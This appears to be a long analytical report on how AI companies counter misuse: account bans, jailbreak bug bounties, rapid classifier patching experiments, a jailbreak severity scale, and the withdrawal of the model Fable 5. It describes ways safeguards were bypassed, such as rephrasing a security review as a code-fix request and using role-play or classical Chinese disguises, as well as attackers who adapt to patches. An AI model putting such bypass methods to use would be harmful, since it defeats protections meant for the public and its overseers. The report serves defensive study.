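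The first ban may still have had some effect. VIGINUM, a French government agency, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. But the operators began using video in the same period, so they may have changed tools without reducing their output. Their audience remained small, with 172 followers on their main X account in August 2025, but its size had been hard to judge from the start. OpenAI later lowered its original estimate of the operation's reach when researchers showed that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional.

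OpenAI says that scam centres, too, very often try to restart after a disruption and change some of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. When WhatsApp banned one centre's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

Attackers who use stolen API keys lose much less from a ban because the account belongs to someone else. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one such key for about three weeks, attacking a French retail chain and probing an identity company, and the activity appeared under the key owner's name. With the 20% daily chance of a ban in the example, an account would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 21 days. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, so this key may have lasted unusually long, but the daily risk of a ban for stolen keys could be much lower than 20%.

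Identity checks do little against stolen keys, since the rightful owner may already have passed one. The company has to disable the key and help the owner find out how it leaked. A thief who still has access to the owner's computer may be able to steal the replacement key too. Anthropic also describes brokers who sell stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who use each key until its allowance runs out and then switch to another. Customers of this market can get around a ban for roughly the price of another key.

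Other attackers use another company's model. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation in 2024 and later linked the people behind it to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI's ban may have pushed them to Anthropic, or they may already have been using both companies' models.

If banned users can switch to another model, a ban prevents only the help they can't get elsewhere. Suppose a company's model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 percentage points, and the best available alternative raises it by 3. Banning the attacker then reduces the chance by only 1 point. A ban has a larger benefit when the company's model is far ahead of the others, or when companies share what they know and ban the same people.

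### Measured effects of takedowns

The figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish on bans and appeals don't show how many banned users return, switch to another model or give up. Researchers have measured these things better for DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, which flood a website with traffic for a fee so that people can't reach it. Police have shut down many booters at once, and researchers can count the attacks before and after.

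*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack records and a statistical model to test whether attacks fell after police action and other disruptions. Taking down individual booters led to short drops. After an FBI operation in December 2018 that combined takedowns with arrests, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. They also fell for 13 weeks after the hacking site HackForums closed the section where booters advertised. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

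A later series of takedowns had a shorter effect. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied two waves of seizures of booter sites that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but under new addresses they had 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most. In the second wave, every seized site came back, typically within two days, and the effect on attacks was minimal.

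These studies have no control group, so other changes at the same time could explain part of a drop. They do show that a service can return within a day and still lose most of its customers for a while. An AI company that looked only at how quickly banned users returned could therefore underestimate the effect of its bans.

The comparison with AI misuse is loose because the police shut down the suppliers, so every customer of a seized booter had to look for another one. An AI company removes individual customers from a service that stays open, which probably disrupts other customers much less. Many booter customers are also casual users who may lose interest when a site disappears, while someone with a serious plan for a biological attack may not. A six-week interruption prevents many attacks that people would otherwise have launched daily, but it may only delay a year-long project by six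 weeks.

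## Patching a newly found jailbreak

A patch blocks a jailbreak for everyone who uses it, including people the company has never identified, whereas a ban stops one account. To patch a classifier, staff usually reproduce a jailbreak that was reported or detected in use, have a language model write many variants of it, and retrain the classifier on those variants together with harmless requests. They then reset the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request, test for new false alarms, release the new version and watch for workarounds.

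### Where reports of jailbreaks come from

A company can patch only jailbreaks it knows about. To learn of those its monitoring misses, it can run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws and report them privately.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of dangerous biology questions. Participants get free access to its latest model and classifiers, and can submit reports at any time. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the four people who found universal jailbreaks in an earlier public challenge took about 50 hours on average. At that pace the top reward comes to $700 an hour, but most people who try will earn nothing.

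Companies can also run a bounty before release. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). If the company patches a jailbreak then, attackers never get to use it, so its exposure time is zero. A report after release may come too late to prevent some misuse, especially if the jailbreak is already circulating on a public forum. Anthropic also asks people to report jailbreaks that are already public.

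Two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, see bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies also warn that unprepared companies might mishandle the reports they receive, according to the trade site Professional Security.

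Outside these programmes, it can be hard to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

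Even a successful report may help only the company that receives it. Participants in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for biological and chemical weapons must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it is unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement and can tell other affected companies, but the programme pays nothing.

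Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments described below support their view for jailbreaks that resemble known ones. Google's argument is more plausible for other jailbreaks, since Anthropic also expects some jailbreaks to take weeks or months to fix.

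### From a report to a new classifier

Staff have to confirm that the jailbreak works and find out which part of the system failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks. If a bug keeps some requests from reaching the classifier, retraining the classifier won't help, so engineers need to fix the software.

This check also protects the retraining. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can get misleading examples into the training data, making the new classifier block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks. Partly for this reason, the Chinese security company Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before its software starts work on a patch. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which has produced most updates to Sangfor's commercial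 classifier since April 2026.

The next step is to turn one jailbreak, or a handful, into a large set of examples, because a classifier trained on a single prompt might learn to recognise only its exact wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a language model imitate the jailbreak's style while asking for other forbidden things, and called this jailbreak proliferation. In a few of the paper's examples, the new prompt no longer asks for anything clearly harmful, and a classifier trained on it may start to block innocent requests. Sangfor's system checks every generated example and sends the faulty ones back.

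Harmless training examples matter as much as harmful ones. If a jailbreak uses role-play, a classifier trained only on harmful role-play may learn to block all fiction, so Sangfor also trains on harmless requests written in the same style as the attack. Its original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After the role-play update, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and flagged only 2% of the harmless ones.

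Retraining changes the scores the classifier gives to every request, so engineers have to reset the threshold. Suppose the old classifier blocks 50 of 10,000 harmless requests, and the retrained one blocks 120 at the same threshold. Engineers can raise the threshold until the retrained classifier also blocks only 50, then check how many jailbreaks it still catches. Without this step, a patch can look good just because the classifier now gives higher scores to all requests, including harmless ones.

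Before release, the company tests the new version on requests that it did not use in training. Sangfor scores each version from 0 to 100 with a measure called F1, which falls both when the classifier misses harmful requests and when it flags harmless ones. The system approves a version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training data. If that score is between 90 and 95, or if the score on an earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points, the system gives the classifier some more training. After two failures, a person takes over.

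The 5-point limit applies to each update separately, so several small losses could add up to a large one. That did not happen in the six updates that Ming and colleagues studied. The score on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, the first threat they patched, was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. It probably helps that Sangfor retrains from the same starting model each time, using the examples it has kept from every earlier threat.

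After releasing the new classifier, the company can run it over stored conversations to find people who used the jailbreak before the patch. The company can then investigate those accounts and look for signs that the same people are trying something new.

### The experiment behind the method

Peng and colleagues built a test, RapidResponseBench, to measure how well a defence could block a kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. The test uses six published attack strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Some of these disguise a request, some give the model misleading instructions, and one works gradually over a conversation.

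For each strategy, the researchers ran attacks on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The defences could learn from examples in the first set. The researchers used the second to test the defences against the same strategy on new requests, and the third to test them against an altered version, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a strategy after a patch.

The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The same input classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened the prompts to each model. The researchers generated 1,000 variants per strategy and compared five ways of using them.

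| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier | Best overall on both the original and the altered attacks |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Very good on the original attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Also weakened considerably on altered attacks |
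| Guard few-shot | Shows the classifier the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new request | Weakened less than the previous two on altered attacks |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder of the model's principles to the user's request | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

With one observed example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and the success rate of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. For example, if 480 of every 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the patch, at most two of the original kind and 32 of the altered kind would succeed afterwards.

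Most of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers had repeated the observed jailbreaks to make the two training sets equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number. The choice of model used to write the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced the success rate by about 40%, though some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

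The researchers also measured how often each system refused harmless requests, using real ChatGPT conversations. All five defences refused more of these requests than before, but the increase was very small for guard fine-tuning. That method had an advantage on this test because its harmless training examples came from the same collection of conversations. The researchers had also filtered out inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the harmless requests that are hardest to classify, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

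### What the experiment assumed

Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. In practice, recognising it may be the slowest step. If monitoring finds a jailbreak two weeks after its first use and the patch then takes three days, the exposure time is 17 days. Halving the patching time would reduce the exposure time only to 15.5 days, but halving the detection time would reduce it to 10.

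The researchers also chose the altered attacks. Each was a single planned change to a known strategy, so the 15-fold reduction applies to those six changes and may not hold for others. An attacker can try many changes and keep whichever works.

No attacker responded to the patch, either. This matters because a persistent attacker could succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 73% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests may fail every time and others succeed easily. One success also gives the attacker only one answer, and 100 attempts in a row may get the account banned. But someone with plenty of accounts and time could still succeed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks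 around it.

They also set out when rapid patching could reduce real misuse. The company has to find jailbreaks early, which is easier if most people who discover them mean well and use methods similar to those of attackers. It then needs procedures for testing and releasing a patch quickly. Attackers must also need sustained access, so that a few answers obtained before the patch do limited harm. The company gets some warning if people tend to try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for anything dangerous.

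Rapid patching, like offline monitoring, works better against slow weapons projects than against break-ins that take hours. Even for a slow project, a patch limits only what the attacker can still learn from the model. A detailed plan the model wrote on the first day remains useful after the jailbreak stops working.

### How fast companies patch

Anthropic has tested the method on attacks by people. According to its 2025 safeguards report, it took about 16,000 prompts from earlier tests in which outsiders tried to get past its classifiers, and split them in half by date. It generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

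This is a harder test than the altered attacks in RapidResponseBench, because Anthropic did not choose how the later attacks differed from the earlier ones. Some attackers may have changed their methods as they learned. But the attackers were working against the old classifier, so the result doesn't show how they would have responded to the new one.

The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate. Deploying it could take days more. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days. Attacks that expose a more basic weakness may need new kinds of defence, which could take weeks or months. The company says its response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much it unlocks, how much work a fix takes and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

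The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless requests. On a set of advanced biology questions, the share it blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist who asked 20 such questions would have about 4.3 blocked instead of 3.6. That is a small change, but five patches that each added as much would double the original rate. Anthropic thinks it can avoid most of the extra blocking by adding more harmless biology to the training data, which also worked for Sangfor.

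Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That share depends on how often they appear and how long each one lasts. If Anthropic patches each jailbreak two days after it becomes public, a new one can appear every 10 to 20 days without exceeding that share. If patching takes 10 days, a new one can appear only every 50 to 100 days. The estimate leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, which may last much longer because nobody reports them.

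Sangfor's figures come from everyday use. Ming and colleagues report that the system produces an update in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. Between April and June 2026 it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. Staff then took over.

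The 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff start to confirm a threat, so they exclude the time it went unnoticed. Sangfor also looks for new kinds of harmful content by grouping unusual conversations, and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30. That suits common misuse, such as requests for help with gambling, but a lone attacker planning something worse might never send 30 requests that the software groups together. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet patch a jailbreak that someone builds up over a long conversation.

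Few other figures exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to collect reports of jailbreaks and publish how long each company takes to fix them. Until somebody does this, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that can train a classifier in 40 minutes usually deploys a patch the next day or the next month.

### When the attacker responds

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier against an automated attacker over 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker tried to disguise requests so the current classifier would misjudge them, and the researchers then retrained the classifier on the results. The attacker also kept adding new methods to its collection.

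Other researchers had already trained models and attackers together in this way. When Qi and colleagues ran their own attacker against four of those models, it got harmful answers to between 92% and 100% of requests, with up to 60 tries at each. The models had learned to resist the attackers they trained with, but not an attacker that used other methods. A company that tests its patches only against its own automated attacker could likewise miss attacks that use other methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that a defence can become too closely fitted to computer-generated tests, and recommends regular attacks by people as well.

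The researchers saved versions of their attacker and classifier at several stages and tested them against each other. One of the later attackers got past an early classifier on 84% of requests. Later classifiers were better at stopping earlier attackers, so training on new attacks had not made them worse at stopping old ones.

They also tested the classifiers on types of attack left out of training. These attacks got past an early classifier 54% of the time and the final one 26% of the time. A classifier trained against an attacker with a fixed set of methods let through 49%, so training against a changing attacker also helped with unfamiliar attacks. The 26% figure could understate the problem, because the unfamiliar attacks did not adapt to the classifier.

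Qi and colleagues also found that training the classifier on disguised harmless requests was important. The final classifier allowed 80% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version trained on undisguised harmless requests allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless requests allowed 25%. Both of those versions caught more harmful requests than the final one, so a company that looked only at blocked attacks would have chosen the version that allowed the fewest harmless requests.

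The automated attacker had no account that could be banned, so the experiment is better evidence about the classifier than about the defenses of a company that also monitors and bans users.

Software companies have dealt with incomplete patches for much longer than AI companies have. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent repair 101 known security flaws while another attacked each repair. In 41% of runs, the repair blocked the original attack, but the attacking agent then found a different way to exploit the same flaw. In 14 cases, the researchers' tests also exposed a gap that human developers had left in an official fix and closed only later, in one case after nine and a half years.

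*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five other programs. After a defending agent stopped one attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests, or about 18%. Some tests ran while the agent was still working on its repair, so the rate for finished repairs could differ. In a separate contest, the attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but that includes rounds in which the repair broke the program.

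These percentages don't carry over directly to jailbreaks. A programmer who finds the underlying mistake can sometimes remove it for good, while a classifier estimates whether a request is dangerous and will always get some wrong, which could make workarounds more common. But the attackers in the contest run by Heldt and colleagues could read the repair, while someone attacking a hosted model usually sees only whether a request gets through. The company's patch also reaches every user at once, whereas many people keep running old software long after a fix is released.

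A lesson from software is to attack the patch as well as test it against the original jailbreak. In the study by Iranmanesh and colleagues, repairs that went through further rounds of attack blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks, compared with 78.1% for repairs made in a single pass. A company can do this without delaying the patch: it can release the new classifier once it has checked for false alarms, then have testers look for workarounds while the classifier blocks the original jailbreak.

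## Deciding how strongly to respond to a reported jailbreak

A company doesn't have to patch every jailbreak reported to it. Some jailbreaks unlock only information that an attacker could find with a search engine, and every patch risks blocking additional harmless requests. Other jailbreaks could be so dangerous that the company shouldn't leave the model running while it trains a new classifier.

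### The possible responses

| Response | Effect on attackers | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the jailbreak alone | None, though the company can still ban people it catches using it | None, unless an attacker harms them |
| Patch the one technique | They have to find a variant or another jailbreak | Some harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak stop working |
| Make the classifier block more | Many variants stop working too | Many harmless requests on the same subject stop working |
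| Restrict access to vetted users | They have to pass the vetting or get hold of an approved account | Anyone who doesn't qualify loses the model, or its most sensitive abilities |
| Withdraw the model | They have to use a different model | So does everyone else |

Anthropic left one reported jailbreak alone in June 2026. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around its safeguards and posted answers on subjects such as chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The hacker had bypassed the model's own refusals but had not disabled the separate classifiers. Anthropic also checked recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards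 to obtain dangerous material. This check was worth doing because the hacker's screenshots couldn't show what other people had obtained.

Vetting helps most when the same request can be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it. Security professionals break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers block this work, and Anthropic says they will keep doing so until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Meanwhile, it offers Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of approved organisations.

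Small organisations may never get that approval. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, argues in the firm's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of those that need the help won't qualify. Vetting can also let in the wrong people. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said Anthropic had revoked Mythos access in a case involving a global telecom company.

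### Weighing false alarms against attacks

Suppose a stricter classifier would prevent two successful attacks a year, and each would have done $10 million more damage than the attacker could have done with other tools. It would then be worth $20 million a year. If it also blocks 5 million more harmless requests a year, it is worth using only if each blocked request costs the user less than $4 on average. A user who gets a slightly weaker answer from another model may lose much less than that, while half an hour of a programmer's time is worth more.

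A company can measure fairly well how many harmless requests a classifier would block by testing it on ordinary traffic, but it knows far less about how many attacks the classifier would prevent. A biological attack could do so much damage that preventing even a very unlikely one could justify millions of false alarms, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, a weaker model answered.

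At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions included a switch to the weaker model. Biologists and security researchers would trigger the classifiers much more often than people asking about everyday topics, so that average is a poor guide to their experience.

In cybersecurity, a classifier's false alarms can lead to the kind of attack it was supposed to prevent. If it blocks a hospital's programmers from using the best model to find a flaw in their software, a criminal with another model may find the flaw first.

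Companies can reduce false alarms by hiding a safeguard, but users object to this. Anthropic originally planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models, but dropped the secrecy within days after strong criticism. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can cover fewer requests and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". When a block is visible, attackers can see which attempts have failed, but honest users can also see that their answer came from a weaker model.

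### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output as good as an expert's, or that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
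- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

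The reviewers add the four scores, and the total determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a prompt that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

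Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a fix will take a long time, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another. Reviewers need this discretion because adding the scores can understate some dangers. A confidential technique that is hard to use and works on few targets would score low on three of the four measures, even if it had revealed an unknown flaw in software that half the world's companies run.

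Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in widely used software in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been severe because it would have given the attacker a large capability gain. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output today would score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0.

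A jailbreak's severity therefore also depends on what other companies allow. If a competitor's model gives the same help freely, the capability gain is zero and a patch, like a ban, achieves little. This reasoning is sound for one company, but if every company follows it, none has a reason to block the request first, even though blocking it together could make the help much harder to get.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws. Many organisations decided which flaws to fix first by their CVSS scores, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. Anthropic's scale similarly leaves out what the jailbroken model can do in a particular setting. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than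 in a customer-service chatbot. The article also argues that an independent body should maintain the scale, rather than the companies whose models it covers. (Its author is a founding member of one such effort.)

The draft does not say which response each severity level calls for. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. For less severe jailbreaks, a company still has to choose between a patch, a stricter classifier and tighter access.

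### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Participants in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Two days after the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards.

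Moussouris, who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request, describes their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to fix the code, it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both accounts may describe the same code, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

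On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a formal directive barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

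On June 26 the government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government withdrew the export controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

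### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the directive that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House had asked the National Security Agency to help review Amazon's findings. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

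Officials had reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. If a simple change of wording could get past the classifiers three days after release, a foreign intelligence agency with more time might get much further. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats, because none surpassed the level set by Mythos.

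Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On the day of the directive, Anthropic argued that narrow jailbreaks are unavoidable, so withdrawing models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

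Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws Amazon reported, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have found, because those flaws were already known or planted for the test. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe trying the technique on harder flaws. A more direct test would check whether Fable 5, when asked to fix code, finds a flaw that Mythos 5 can find but weaker models can't.

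By Anthropic's account, the bypass added no capability, so it would rate CJS-0 on the company's later scale. Officials would presumably have rated it higher, because they were worried about what the model might do after further attempts. A shared scale could have made this disagreement clearer, but the two sides would still have had to decide whether to score the demonstrated output or the likely next one.

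They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the company's chief executive had refused a government request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic received no details and never refused to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the directive to a separate concern that a Chinese-linked organisation had gained access to Mythos.

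More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for its factual basis and technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Patch speed and untested variants

Anthropic announced the new classifier eighteen days after the directive. The patch may have taken much less time, since this period also included negotiations and government testing. Anthropic does not say when it started or finished training the classifier.

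Withdrawing the model probably limited exposure more than the patch did. The public could use the technique on Fable 5 only from June 9 until the evening of June 12, about three and a half days. If Anthropic had kept the model running and released the same classifier on July 1, the public could have used the technique for about 22 days. Anthropic does not say whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers used it during those first days, though it could have checked its stored conversations.

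The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for variants, such as the same request reworded or spread over several turns. It reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This outside evidence is useful, but without success rates it doesn't show how much the patch helped or how well the patch handled variants.

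Other jailbreaks may also have survived. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug bounty firm 0DIN found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8. The suspension cut the testing short. The count doesn't show how much these jailbreaks unlocked, or whether the new classifier stops them. Three days after the model's return, *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (Red Hot Cyber, 2026) repeated a researcher's social media claim to have partly bypassed the new safeguards, which is weak evidence without confirmation.

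Moussouris argues that no patch can really fix this kind of jailbreak, because defenders should be asking models to repair code. A classifier that catches more variants of the request will also catch more ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. Without that number, outsiders can't judge whether the patch was worth the extra false alarms, particularly if the jailbreak helped attackers so little.

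Anthropic later relaxed some of its other restrictions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 7 update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules that define which biology questions are dangerous, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but didn't publish how many it missed before or after the update. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their work.

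For cybersecurity, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 5 as an alternative to Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 lets users scan source code for flaws and switches to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so jailbreaking it should help an attacker less. The August update to Fable 5 covered only biology, and Anthropic's post about it gives no figures for the coding and debugging requests affected by the June patch.

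## What company reports on disrupted misuse can and cannot show

Much of what outsiders know about people who misuse AI comes from disruption reports, which AI companies write about their own work. These reports are good evidence that a particular kind of misuse happens, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or whether it is growing, because they cover only the cases that a company found and chose to publish.

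### What a report contains

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes most cases under four headings: the actor, their behaviour, the "completions" they got from the model, and the impact. One case is a romance scam, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers placed social media ads for a fake dating service, where a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men on to Telegram. Scammers using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI judged the impact mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

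Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more technical detail. Most cases have a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and many include web domains and network addresses that other companies can look for in their own records.

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays on one platform, to Category Six. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts Chinese campaigns about electricity prices and US tariffs in Category One, because OpenAI found no evidence that they had spread beyond one platform. Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. In October, OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to a Russian operation that ran a fake think-tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*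 reports that the campaign had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

### How a case gets into a report

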